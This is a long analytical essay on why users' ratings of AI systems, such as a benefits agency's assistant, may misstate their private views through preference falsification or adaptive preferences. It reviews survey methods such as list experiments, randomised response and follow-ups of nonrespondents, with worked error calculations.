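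Forums fall between these extremes, because their readers see some complaints and miss others. Brichoux and Johnson point out that citizens in Kuran's formal model have complete information about what others express. They simulated people scattered over a grid of 1,600 cells who could see only their own neighbourhood. In many runs, protest never spread beyond scattered individuals. Under some conditions, a surprisingly small group of activists who protested regardless of what others did could set off a large and lasting protest. The simulated people wanted to help the movement succeed and had no reputation to protect, so this isn't a direct test of Kuran's theory, but it does suggest that a few persistent critics on a forum could have a disproportionately large effect.

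Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, treat a tendency to reverse suddenly as the mark of a norm that rests on falsification. They contrast such norms with pluralistic ignorance, in which people are wrong about what others do. For instance, students who overestimate how much other students drink tend to change slowly when they learn the real figures. Sudden reversal is a less reliable sign of falsification for AI products, since an app's reviews can collapse either because people have stopped pretending or because an update broke the app.

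The bad reviews might not be sincere either. Kuran (1990) observed in *Private and Public Preferences* that a person may join a riot against the government only because staying on the sidelines looks dangerous. Joining shows, trivially, that the person preferred rioting to not rioting, but not that they want a new government. Similarly, if a forum turns against a companion app and mocks anyone who defends it, contented users have a reason to complain. A five-star rating is ambiguous in the same way, because it shows only that the user preferred clicking five stars to the other options on that form.

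### Politeness, silence and other near relations

A rating can differ from what the user thinks for several other reasons, which need different remedies. We can distinguish many of these from falsification by asking whether the user would answer differently if nobody could trace the answer, though each has borderline cases.

Politeness overlaps with Kuran's concept. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reviewing Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* in The New Republic, gives the example of a party at an employer's house, where guests say they enjoyed the food and the company whatever they thought. This is preference falsification, because the guests are responding to social pressure. But many people would also praise a bad dinner cooked by a neighbour who had no power over them. When a user types "thanks, that's great" to a chatbot, it is often this kind of habit, and a developer who counts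 it as approval is mistaking a convention for an opinion. The hard case is a claimant who always gives five stars, to taxi drivers and benefits assistants alike, and who would also be afraid to give the assistant fewer. Either motive would have been enough to produce the rating. If the form were anonymous, the claimant would no longer be afraid but would still give five stars out of habit.

Kuran distinguishes preference falsification from self-censorship, which is withholding an opinion without expressing a false one. A frightened claimant who skips the star rating leaves a gap in the data, whereas one who gives five stars adds a false entry. The distinction is less clear when the operator decides how to interpret silence. If the agency states on a form that it will take no reply as satisfaction, a dissatisfied claimant who reads this and doesn't reply lets the agency record a false approval.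 This is falsification if the claimant kept quiet because of the pressure, but not if they simply didn't bother to reply.

Kuran also described knowledge falsification, in which people misrepresent what they know because of social pressure, usually to make a false preference believable. A claimant who has decided to look satisfied will also answer "no" when the form asks whether the assistant made any mistakes, even after watching it misread the date on a hospital letter. This false answer may harm the agency more than an inflated score would, because the agency could learn from a low score only that something was wrong, but from the misread date it could learn what to fix. Other people lose the information too. Kuran argued that when people keep an institution's faults to themselves for long enough, newcomers who learn only what others feel safe saying may come to support it sincerely. That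 would be one way to form an adaptive preference, different from that of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour.

Knowledge falsification can also occur alone. Suppose a claimant really likes the assistant, because it answers at midnight and is never impatient, but hides the misread date for fear that reporting an error would delay the claim. The claimant gives five stars sincerely but falsely answers "no" to the question about mistakes. Even if the agency confirmed that the claimant was satisfied, it would be wrong to trust the rest of the form.

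Strategic misreporting has a different motive, which is to change what the system does. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a rater enters 0 to drag down an average. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, think this isn't yet a major issue for chatbots but will probably become one as algorithms make more consequential decisions and the people affected start to fight over how the algorithms behave. They cite work by Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that raters can manipulate standard training on human feedback.

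Wojtowicz and colleagues look for strategyproof procedures, in which no participant can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. In one, people vote on each choice the system will face. A vote records only which option a person prefers, so nobody gains by exaggerating how much they care. Another, "random dictatorship", draws one participant by lot and adopts that person's preferences. Lying doesn't help participants who aren't drawn, and the one who is drawn could get something they didn't want.

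These procedures wouldn't help a claimant who fears a penalty. If the agency can see each vote, that claimant will vote for the assistant under any counting rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that people care about what the system will do. Kuran leaves out this intrinsic utility and considers reputational and expressive utility, which their definition of strategyproofness omits. Anonymity removes a reason to falsify, but a rater who wants to steer the system can lie just as well on an unsigned form.

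A companion-app user may inflate a rating for fear that the company will withdraw the product if its ratings fall. This is strategic misreporting, because the feared loss depends on the average rating, and the user would give the same answer on an anonymous form. The case is harder to classify because the user is also responding to the company's power, as in falsification.

The remaining alternative to falsification is sincere error. A claimant who doesn't know that the assistant overlooked a decisive letter would give the same mistaken rating in a completely private survey. Errors become harder to tell from falsification when people learn from each other. Rasmusen describes a group in a Korean restaurant that lets one member choose the dishes because the others trust that person's judgement more than their own. A user who is unsure about an answer may click thumbs-up after seeing that thousands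 of others liked it. That user may be deferring in the same way, or may not want to disagree with the majority. The click is the same in both cases, and the user may not know which motive led to it.

### How solid are the two motives?

Rasmusen complained that Kuran mostly takes his three kinds of utility as given. He found expressive utility especially doubtful. He wrote that many people don't care at all about expressing themselves, and that those who do may be trying to stand out. If everyone else values 30, a person who wants to be different might shout "100!"

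If Rasmusen is right about the indifferent people, ratings are less reliable than Kuran's theory implies. Someone with no interest in honesty has e = 0, so under any pressure the formula gives the safe score of 90 whatever they privately think, and their rating contains no information about the assistant. People who enjoy defiance distort the data in the other direction. Sunstein also thought that Kuran paid too little attention to people who treat a bad reputation as a benefit. In the formula their r is negative, and a claimant with e = 2 and r = −0.5 reports 10 when the private score is 30. Both groups are consistent with the idea that pressure changes answers, but they make it risky to correct for pressure by subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's rating.

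Rasmusen also asked why people should care about someone else's preferences. Golman (2021) suggests in *Acceptable Discourse* that they care because opinions are evidence of values. A person who opposes affirmative action may have racist values or may believe that the policy creates inequity, and listeners can't be sure which. People therefore hide unpopular opinions to protect their image, or add a factual reason that makes the opinion look more innocent.

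An official who sees a one-star rating similarly can't tell whether the claimant is ungrateful and difficult or the assistant made a mistake. A comment such as "it misread the date on my letter" points to a mistake, so a comment box could make low ratings somewhat safer to give. Golman also shows that, in some conditions, the pressure to conform grows as more people express the approved opinion. If nearly every claimant gives five stars, an official might infer more about a claimant from a one-star rating than if low ratings were common.

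Golman explains reputational utility better than Kuran did, but he adds less to the explanation of expressive utility. He assumes that people value authenticity, much as Kuran assumed that they value integrity. This is plausible, since some people speak up even when doing so hurts them. But neither theory quantifies how much a tired person clicking through a feedback form values authenticity or integrity.

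### Pressure from peers and pressure from above

Another objection concerns the source of the pressure. Elster (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, distinguished peer pressure from state coercion. Kuran had emphasised peer pressure even when writing about dictatorships. According to Sunstein, Kuran's book argues that communist states often lacked the resources to rule by terror alone and lasted largely because of what people thought their neighbours believed.

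Any pressure on people who rate AI systems usually comes from those with power over them. The claimant isn't worried about what other claimants will think, and probably doesn't know any. Only part of Kuran's theory therefore applies. People face the same trade-off between honesty and safety whoever does the punishing, but his account of thresholds depends on the pressure easing as more people speak out. That tends to happen when the punishment is a neighbour's contempt, whereas an agency that slows the claims of people who complain can keep doing so just as easily however many complain.

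Kuran has a partial reply, because his 1989 model allows a party's leaders to reward people directly as well as through its supporters. People can also be safer from a superior when many of them complain. An agency can slow one complainer's claim as a warning to others, but if it slowed ten thousand claims, newspapers would report it. Claimants have this protection only if they know about one another. The call-centre worker is under pressure both from a manager who reads the form and from colleagues, who may resent the worker for causing trouble or, once opinion among them shifts, for flattering the manager. Hiding the form from the manager would remove only part of this pressure.

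### Is there a private score to hide?

The formula assumed that the claimant had already settled on a private score of 30 and only had to decide whether to reveal it. Sunstein doubted that people have such settled private preferences. Their most private views come from families, neighbours and newspapers, so it is too simple to call these views "true" and the public ones "false". He thought the public view can even be the more authentic one. For example, a racist who is ashamed of his racism may say in public what he considers right on reflection.

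Users of AI systems can be divided in the same way. Someone might enjoy an assistant that praises every draft, yet say in a survey that they want blunt criticism, partly because that is the respectable answer. The survey answer could still be closer to what they want on reflection. So an operator that finds a gap between private and expressed approval shouldn't automatically train on private approval.

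Ross and Wang follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating beliefs and preferences as descriptions that people give of themselves and others to make sense of behaviour, rather than as hidden objects inside the head. On this view, a purely private preference is an idealisation that makes the model easier to work with. Ross and Wang think that students who drink heavily because they believe everyone else does may have no opinion about how much students ought to drink. Some claimants are surely in that position. They wanted the payment, put up with the chat, and had no view of the assistant until a form asked for one. Even if a survey promised them complete secrecy, they would make up their answer on the spot.

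For such people there may be nothing to falsify, and a five-star rating from them is closer to noise. The objection doesn't rule out falsification in general, which requires only that the same person, knowing the same things, would report something different if the report could have no consequences. The person doesn't need a rating already stored in their head. Ross and Wang similarly define falsifiers as people who express contradictory preferences to different audiences. A claimant who gives the assistant five stars and then tells a sister that it was degrading fits that description, and a researcher could in principle observe both statements. But Ross and Wang expect falsifiers to repeat the false answer to any interviewer they don't take to be on their side, so an official-looking survey might miss the contradiction.

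## Measuring the gap between expressed and private approval

Researchers can't observe private approval directly, but they can ask similar users the same question in two ways and compare the answers. Suppose the benefits agency randomly assigns claimants either a form that an official can read or one that nobody can trace. The difference between the two groups' average ratings estimates how much the official's access inflates ratings. A claimant who has sincerely come to like the assistant because they have no alternative will praise it on either form, so this comparison can't detect adapted approval.

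In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) give four conditions that must all hold before a sensitive question distorts someone's answer. The respondent has somebody in mind who might care about the answer, thinks that person could discover or guess it, thinks they know which answer is wanted, and expects to suffer for giving a different one. A claimant rating a chat may well meet all four. The claimant thinks of an official, the chat window is tied to the claimant's name, five stars is obviously the welcome answer, and the feared consequence could be a slower claim. An operator that wants candid answers from claimants has to remove at least one of these conditions.

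### Changing who asks

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether people soften their criticism of a machine when they evaluate it on the machine itself. A computer tutored and tested each participant, then gave a favourable assessment of its own performance. Participants then answered 21 questions about that performance, a third of them on the same computer, a third on another computer across the room, and a third on paper. In two studies of 30 people each, those who answered on the same computer rated it higher than the others did. Nass later wrote that participants adamantly denied having responded socially to the computer.

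The differences ranged from about one to two standard deviations. At two standard deviations, a typical person answering on the tutoring computer would rate it higher than about 98 percent of people answering elsewhere. Social psychologists rarely find effects that large, and with only ten people in each group, a study that finds any effect is likely to overestimate it.

FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication of the finding, by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), and classes it as failed. They had 107 students at a German military university chat with a humanoid robot for about a minute and a half. The same robot, a different robot or a tablet then asked the students to rate the first robot and the conversation on five-point scales. The robot's average likability rating was 3.05 when it asked about itself, 2.78 when the other robot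 asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. For the quality of the conversation, the averages were 4.16, 4.13 and 4.36. None of these differences was significant, and both averages were highest when the tablet asked, although students were expected to be franker with it and so give lower ratings.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect. Leichtmann and Nitsch calculated that they would have needed 222 participants to detect an effect of typical size for social psychology. The chat was also short and pleasant, so people had little criticism to hold back.

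Results for other machines are mixed. Hoffmann and colleagues found that people rated a life-sized virtual character as more competent when it questioned them than when they filled in a questionnaire in the same room, but three other ratings did not differ in this way. Carolus and colleagues asked 108 people to rate a smartphone they had just used. Ratings were almost the same whether people answered on that phone or on another unfamiliar one, but lower when they answered on their own phone. The "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory holds that people apply the rules of human company to computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, rejected the theory for the kind of machine that inspired it.

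If politeness depended on how human a machine seems, adding a face or a voice to a questionnaire should make people's answers more flattering. Tourangeau (2001) raised this possibility for computerised surveys, and Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger tested it in three studies, each with more than 1,000 people. They found only one significant effect, which was very small. The studies measured how people presented themselves, not how they rated the machine, but their size makes them better evidence than the original experiments of how strongly such cues affect answers.

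In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) gave forty students a mock job interview over an audio link. Like a benefits assistant, the interviewer had some power over the participants. All the students heard the same distorted recording, but half believed the interviewer was a person and half believed it was an artificially intelligent program. Students smiled more at the supposed person and filled silences more often, which Aharoni and Fridlund interpreted as greater efforts to manage the impression they made. This suggests that a computer interviewer puts people under less social pressure than a human one.

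The students' ratings of the interviewer didn't differ by label, though the experiment was too small to rule out a difference. But students who got the job rated the interviewer as more likeable and more expert than rejected students did, even though the experimenters had fixed the outcomes in advance and the interviewer was the same recording throughout.

When a benefits agency asks claimants to rate its AI assistant, the timing can distort the ratings. Claimants asked before a decision may fear that their rating will affect it, while those asked afterwards may rate the decision rather than the assistant. The agency could collect ratings only after the decision is final and report those from successful and refused claimants separately. If both groups rate a new version of the assistant higher, more generous decisions are less likely to be the reason.

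### Assistants that ask about themselves

Current chatbots converse far more convincingly than a 1990s computer, which might revive the politeness effect, but they are also so familiar that people may not bother with manners. No published experiment appears to have used a current chatbot to repeat the comparison by Nass and colleagues. The nearest evidence concerns tone. In the 250,000 conversations covered by *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), users were blunt in 81.5 percent, polite in 5.6 percent and deferential in 0.4 percent. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues, who found that politeness fades faster with an AI system than between people, and that a human-like avatar slows the decline.

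People who give blunt commands might still soften a rating, because a command, unlike a low rating, doesn't criticise anyone. The way a chatbot is presented can also affect how people respond to it. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as human, although most of them suspected it was a chatbot. Disclosing personal matters is different from rating a product, but an assistant with a name and a warm manner could plausibly get kinder ratings than a plain form.

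Measuring this gap has become a practical problem because AI assistants now interview their own users. Anthropic built a tool that uses its model Claude to interview people in detail about how they use AI and feel about it. Social Science Space's *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* (2026) reports that the tool collected answers from nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, the company removed identifying details before a small team of its researchers analysed the answers. The answers concerned AI in general, not only Claude, so politeness towards the interviewer should have affected them less.

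Most of these people had little to fear from Anthropic, so the four conditions suggest a small bias. Removing names protects people from later readers, but it can't undo any politeness during the interview, when Claude is asking the questions. Anthropic could measure that politeness by assigning some users at random to answer the same questions on another organisation's plain web form. Neither version is likely to reach people who have given up on Claude, because Anthropic offers the tool to people on its Free, Pro and Max plans.

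The evidence that people are polite to machines is too weak to justify lowering every rating that an assistant collects about itself. It does justify collecting ratings through a separate form, since that takes little effort. But the form helps a frightened claimant only if it also changes who can read the answer.

### Changing who can see the answer

Quirk's, a trade magazine for market researchers, describes surveys that put identical questions to people in interviews, by telephone, on paper and by computer. Answers became kinder and less frank as human presence increased. Even on paper, people answered differently when others were nearby. The frankest complaints about services with known problems came from people at their own computers. This is a practitioner's account of several projects, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

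Patients have more at stake than shoppers because they may need the same clinic again. *How Reliable Are Surveys of Client Satisfaction with Healthcare Services?* (Glick, 2009) compared interviews at health facilities in Madagascar with matched data from household surveys. Patients interviewed as they left gave inflated answers to subjective questions about how staff had treated them and the quality of the consultation, but not to more factual questions about the building and supplies.

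A benefits agency could use this by asking claimants whether the assistant was helpful and whether it requested the hospital letter. Pressure can distort factual answers too, since a frightened claimant may deny seeing a mistake. But the agency can check some of these answers against its own records, and if they are often wrong in the assistant's favour, it has reason to distrust the star ratings as well.

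Online marketplaces provide larger comparisons. On eBay, buyers and sellers once rated each other in public, and a buyer who left a bad rating risked getting one back. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) studied this pattern and tested alternative designs in the laboratory. One hid each side's rating until both had rated. Another added a rating that only buyers could give, so sellers couldn't respond in kind. These changes made ratings more informative by limiting retaliation.

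Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*, tested a similar change on Airbnb, where guests and hosts review each other. For one random group, Airbnb hid each review until both sides had written theirs, and for the other it published each review immediately. Hiding reviews reduced retaliation and lowered ratings. It also led more people to leave a review, partly because they were curious what the other side had written. More accurate feedback didn't noticeably improve the matches people made on the site.

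A rater can also inflate a public score for the other person's sake. Filippas, Horton and Golden studied an online labour market where employers rated freelancers in *Reputation Inflation* (2022). Public scores rose for years, more than improvements in the work could explain. The platform then added a private question whose answer the freelancer wouldn't see, and some employers who praised a freelancer in public were critical in private. When the platform later published averages of the private answers, those answers started to inflate too. Averaging made it hard for a freelancer to identify a critic, so fear of retaliation is an unlikely explanation. Employers apparently didn't want to damage someone's livelihood.

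Anonymity does little to make raters candid if they are like the companion-app user who wants the app to survive. It would help more with a claimant who fears an official, provided the agency can't trace the answer and the claimant believes that it can't.

Both requirements are hard to meet in a chat window where the claimant has already given a name and a case number. Having an independent body run the survey would help. That body should also withhold results for very small groups, because if four claimants at a local office give an average of one star, the official there knows that each of them gave one star.

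Power is distributed differently in marketplaces than in benefits offices. Buyers and sellers on eBay had roughly equal power to hurt each other's reputation, and employers on the labour platform usually had more power than freelancers. These studies therefore show that visibility changes ratings even without much dependence, but they don't measure how large the change would be for someone who depends on the party being rated.

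### Hiding each answer in a list

To run a list experiment, the agency would split 2,000 claimants at random into two groups of 1,000. It would show one group four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I have moved house in the past five years", and ask each claimant how many are true, but not which ones. The other group would see the same four statements and a fifth, "I am satisfied with how the assistant handled my claim."

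Suppose the average count is 2.10 in the first group and 2.72 in the second. Random assignment makes the groups alike on the other four statements, apart from chance, so the extra 0.62 must come from the fifth. An estimated 62 percent of claimants therefore privately approve. If 85 percent say they are satisfied when the agency asks directly, the gap is 23 percentage points.

A claimant who answers "two" reveals almost nothing, but one who answers "zero" reveals that they are not satisfied. The agency should therefore choose harmless statements so that almost everyone can count at least one. It should also avoid statements it can check. A benefits agency knows who has moved house, for example, and if its records covered all four harmless statements, it could subtract the number that are true from a claimant's count and learn whether the claimant is satisfied.

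In Kramon's survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election, which Blair and colleagues use as their example, the gap between direct answers and the list experiment depended on the exact question. The two methods gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a politician. But the list experiment gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had been influenced by the money when they voted, apparently because this was harder to admit than receiving it.

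The same survey shows how imprecise lists can be. The published counts imply that about 20 percent of people received money and about 23 percent voted for someone because of it. The second group can't be larger than the first, so the difference is presumably noise.

### When a biased question is more accurate

The list pays for secrecy with precision. Only half of the claimants see the statement about the assistant, and their answers to it are mixed up with bicycles and house moves. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of the estimate, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

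√(1/1000 + 1/1000) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points

A 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about 53 to 71 percent, which is wide but well below 85. With 200 claimants in each group, the standard error is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.10, or 10 points, and the interval runs from about 42 to 82 percent. The agency would learn little about private approval except that it was probably lower than the direct answers suggest.

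A direct question to 2,000 claimants has a standard error of only about 1 point, but pressure may bias it. To compare the methods, we can combine both kinds of error:

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

With a bias of 23 points, the direct question has a total error of about 23 points, against 4.5 for a list that works as intended. If the bias were only 3 points, the direct question's total error would be √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 points, making it more accurate than the list despite its known bias. With 400 claimants in total, a direct question with a bias of 8 points would have a total error of just over 8, still lower than the list's 10.

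Blair and colleagues made this comparison with values typical of published list experiments. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, with 1,000 respondents a list is more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points. A list would need about 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. Blair and colleagues analysed 264 list experiments, and 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

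Better designs make list experiments more precise. In a double list, everyone answers two lists with different harmless statements, and each person sees the sensitive statement in one of them. This roughly halves the variance, as doubling the sample would. Choosing harmless statements that people rarely agree with together also helps, because people's counts then vary less.

An AI developer usually wants to know which of two versions people prefer, and lists are especially poor at measuring that. With 2,000 respondents, two groups must differ by more than 20 percentage points before a standard list has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A direct question gives a much more precise comparison. Its bias cancels out if pressure raises the ratings of both versions by the same amount, but not if claimants feel safer criticising one version than the other. Lists are therefore better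 suited to occasional large audits of the direct ratings than to routine tests of every update.

### What lists have found elsewhere

Blair and colleagues gathered published and unpublished list experiments up to the end of 2017 and compared each with a direct question. In the table, a positive number means more people agreed with the statement when asked directly than the list experiment indicated. The second column shows whether researchers expected people to overreport or underreport agreement.

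| Topic | Expected misreporting | Direct minus list, in points (95% interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Too much | +14 (7 to 21) | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Too little | −8 (−16 to 0) | 13 |
| Vote buying | Too little | −8 (−13 to −4) | 19 |
| Voter turnout | Too much | +7 (−1 to 14) | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Too little | +4 (−2 to 9) | 9 |
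| Religious prejudice | Too little | −1 (−7 to 4) | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Too little | −1 (−8 to 6) | 16 |
| Attitudes about sexual orientation | Too much | −2 (−19 to 14) | 5 |

People seem to have reported their prejudices about as freely when asked directly as in list experiments, which surprised Blair and colleagues. The average gap between the two methods was largest where people had reason to fear a government. A benefits claimant has less to fear than a dissident, but both are asked about a powerful body that could harm them. The result on authoritarian regimes is therefore more relevant to claimants than the result on prejudice, where people who answer candidly mainly risk embarrassment.

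Subtracting 14 points from the agency's ratings would be a mistake because the gap varies widely between places. Blair and colleagues expect half of the true gaps to fall between 5 and 24 points, and 95 percent between −14 and 42. The averages also depend on the list experiment working properly in each study. They are still a reason for the agency to run its own test, especially since a gap of 14 points would be large enough to make a list experiment of moderate size worthwhile.

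Surveys in Russia show how hard the results can be to interpret. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used lists in early 2015 and estimated that about 80 percent of Russians supported President Vladimir Putin, within 10 points of the figure from direct questions. Taken at face value, the team's lists from late 2020 to mid-2022 put his support 10 to 20 points below the opinion polls. But placebo lists, which tested statements that people had no reason to hide, also produced underestimates. Frye and colleagues concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

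A longer list may lead people to miss an item when they count, a problem called artificial deflation. Suppose that claimants in the agency's experiment who saw five statements undercounted by a tenth of a statement on average. A true private approval rate of 72 percent would then have produced the same 62 percent estimate, and miscounting, not fear, would explain almost half of the apparent 23-point gap.

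The agency could check for this with a third group, whose fifth statement is harmless and has a known answer. If records show that 90 percent of claimants have sent in a document this year, but the list implies 80 percent, the longer list is probably lowering the estimate by about 10 points. This check also has a standard error of 4.5 points, so it gives only a rough correction, and the longer list may not lower the estimate for documents as much as it does for satisfaction.

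The gap is larger in China. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that support for the Chinese Communist Party was above 90 percent when people were asked directly and between 50 and 70 percent in list experiments. They regard the lower figures as an upper bound on support, because some people may be too frightened to answer even a list honestly. Deflation would have the opposite effect, making support look lower than it is. A gap of 20 to 40 points is hard to attribute to careless counting alone, but it isn't a precise measure of fear.

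Another limit of lists, which matters for companion apps, is that they hide an answer from other people but not from the person giving it. A user who doesn't want to admit, even to themselves, that they regret the hours spent with a companion has the same reason not to admit it on a list.

### Hiding an answer with a die

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects people by adding chance to their answers. In one common version, each claimant privately rolls a die before answering whether they are satisfied. Those who roll a one must answer "yes", those who roll a six must answer "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. Nobody who sees a "no" can be sure it reflects the claimant's opinion.

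The agency can still recover the overall rate because it knows how a die behaves. If p is the share of claimants who privately approve, the share who answer "yes" should be

1/6 + (4/6)p

If 58 percent answer "yes", then p = (0.58 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 0.62. With 2,000 claimants, the standard error is about 1.7 points, compared with 4.5 points for the list.

The protection is only partial. If 62 percent of claimants privately approve, an official who knows nothing else about a claimant should estimate a 38 percent chance that the claimant is dissatisfied before seeing the answer, about 75 percent after a "no", and about 11 percent after a "yes". A cautious claimant who understands this will say "yes" whatever the die shows.

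That would seriously distort the result. If every claimant who rolled a six said "yes" and all the others followed the rules, the share answering "yes" would rise to about 75 percent, and the formula would give an approval rate of 87 percent. This is higher than the 85 percent from the agency's direct question, even though the method was designed to reveal hidden disapproval.

The die must also be physical, because if the assistant's own software generated the roll, the operator could record it and work out which answers were truthful. A claimant could use a coin or die at home, but would have to trust an unfamiliar procedure from an agency whose small print they already doubted. A list is easier to explain, which may justify its extra noise when people are anxious or in a hurry.

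### People who do not answer

All of these methods need people to answer, and frightened or exhausted users may not. Missing answers can bias ratings in either direction. Ratings may look worse than users' actual opinions if contented users see no reason to fill in a form while dissatisfied users complain, and better if dissatisfied users stay silent to avoid trouble.

On eBay, silence seems to have hidden some dissatisfaction. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, noticed that almost all buyer feedback was positive, so they calculated each seller's positive ratings as a share of all sales, including those without a rating. This measure helped predict whether buyers would return to eBay after dealing with the seller. A claimant can't switch to another provider, so to interpret silence in the same way, the agency would need other outcomes, such as abandoned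 claims or appeals.

Skipped questions can also point to a gap between expressed and private approval. If 2 percent of claimants skip a question about whether the text was readable and 14 percent skip one about whether the assistant was fair, haste alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Shen and Truex compared refusals to answer survey questions across countries, and Blair and colleagues found those results consistent with the gaps that list experiments showed under authoritarian governments. But some claimants may skip the fairness question because they have no opinion, so the 12-point difference alone doesn't measure fear.

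When the agency does not know why some claimants did not respond, it can still calculate how much their answers could change the result. Suppose 10,000 claimants receive a survey, 4,000 answer, and 85 percent of those, or 3,400, say they are satisfied. Overall satisfaction could then be anywhere from 34 percent, if none of the other 6,000 is satisfied, to 94 percent, if all of them are.

These limits assume that every answer is sincere. If a list experiment showed that only 62 percent of the people who answered were privately satisfied, the range for all claimants would be about 25 to 85 percent. Including people who abandoned their claims before the survey went out would widen the range further, so the agency should count claimants from their first conversation with the assistant, not their last.

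A follow-up with a random sample of silent claimants narrows the range much more than another mass reminder would. Suppose an independent interviewer contacts 300 of the 6,000 and gets answers from 200, of whom 120 are satisfied. Then between 120 and 220 of the 300 must be satisfied, or 40 to 73 percent. If the sample represents the silent claimants, overall satisfaction is between 58 and 78 percent, apart from sampling error. Even the top of that range is below the 85 percent the agency would have reported from its original survey.

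## Adaptive preferences: coming to like what one is stuck with

The benefits agency can learn from a private survey what claimants sincerely think of its AI assistant, but not how they came to think it. Suppose that two years ago the agency closed a local office where claimants could talk to a caseworker and sent everyone to the assistant. One claimant was angry and wanted the office back. Today the same claimant gives the assistant five stars on a form nobody can trace and tells a sister that it is better than the office ever was.

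The agency might cite this claimant as proof that closing the office was right. The social theorist Jon Elster explained the flaw in that reasoning in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a hungry fox that can't reach some ripe grapes and decides they are sour. Utilitarians who judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants would have to say the fox loses nothing by going without. But the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because it is convinced it can't have them, so its opinion is a poor excuse for keeping them from it. Similarly, if closing the office changed the claimant's opinion, the agency can't use that opinion to defend the closure.

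Elster called such preferences adaptive, and reserved the word for changes that people neither choose nor notice. Later writers use it more broadly. Here, an adaptive preference is any sincere preference that a person formed or changed because something restricted their options.

The claimant may have adapted by changing a belief, such as falsely remembering hour-long queues at the office, or by changing a taste, such as no longer caring about talking to a person. The agency could check the memory of the queues against its old records, but no record could show whether the claimant is wrong to care less about human contact.

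### How the same five stars can arise

A claimant who praised the assistant out of fear but told their sister they missed the office would be falsifying a preference. This claimant's five-star rating is sincere, but several other histories could have led to it.

Resignation is easily mistaken for adaptation. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, imagines a student whose first choice is to compose music, followed by philosophy and then law. When she learns that she lacks the talent to compose, she chooses philosophy. Her ranking hasn't changed, so her preferences haven't adapted. Her preference becomes adaptive in Enoch's sense only if she convinces herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could become a great composer. Similarly, a resigned claimant would still rank the office first, the assistant second and paper forms third. They might honestly rate the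 assistant highly and still go back to the office if they could.

Someone who chooses differently only because one option has become harder to use hasn't adapted their preferences either. If the agency had moved the office fifty miles away, a claimant might use the assistant to avoid the journey while still thinking that the caseworkers did a better job.

Through habituation, a person comes to mind something less, but their ranking of the options may stay the same. Enoch cites work by the philosopher Peter Railton on people with a colostomy, a surgical opening through which the bowel empties into a bag. They were happier than they had expected to be, and those with a permanent colostomy were happier than those with a temporary one, but they would still have preferred to live without it. Similarly, a habituated claimant no longer minds the chat window but would still rather talk to a person.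 Their satisfaction score would rise even though their preference hadn't changed.

The claimant may also have learned what the assistant does well. Perhaps it answers at midnight, explains official letters in plain words and never loses a document. In that case, the closure pushed the claimant into trying the assistant, but its qualities changed their mind, and would have done so even if the claimant had tried it while the office was open.

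Elster distinguished adaptation from character planning, in which people deliberately change what they want. A claimant might decide that resenting the closure is exhausting and try to notice what the assistant does well. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon describes a fox that knows it can't reach the grapes and, without fooling itself, consciously cultivates a taste for a sweeter, lower-hanging fruit.

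In the sour-grapes version, the office had shut, and missing it was painful and pointless. Over some months, without doing anything deliberate or learning anything new about the office, the claimant began to remember the caseworkers as brusque, although they had praised them at the time. Kay, Jiminez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons*, cite research suggesting that normal, healthy people adjust in this way, valuing what they have more and the alternatives less. So the claimant's change of mind wouldn't make them unusual or foolish.

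If the assistant had won the claimant over, for instance by flattering them, the claimant would have an induced preference, which is sincere but produced by the conduct of the system the user is judging. One person can go through several of these processes. A claimant might have learned that the assistant is fast and also talked themselves out of missing the caseworker.

### What is wrong with an adapted preference?

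Philosophers disagree about why such preferences are suspect, and their accounts give different verdicts on the claimant.

For Elster, whether an adapted preference is suspect depends on how it formed. It is suspect if the claimant came to think less of the office without noticing, because it had closed, but not if they set out to like the assistant. Enoch explains the suspicion by distinguishing a reason to want a belief from evidence that it is true. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have only the first. Likewise, the claimant feels better for no longer missing the office, which is a good reason to be glad of the new preference but doesn't show that the assistant does a better job.

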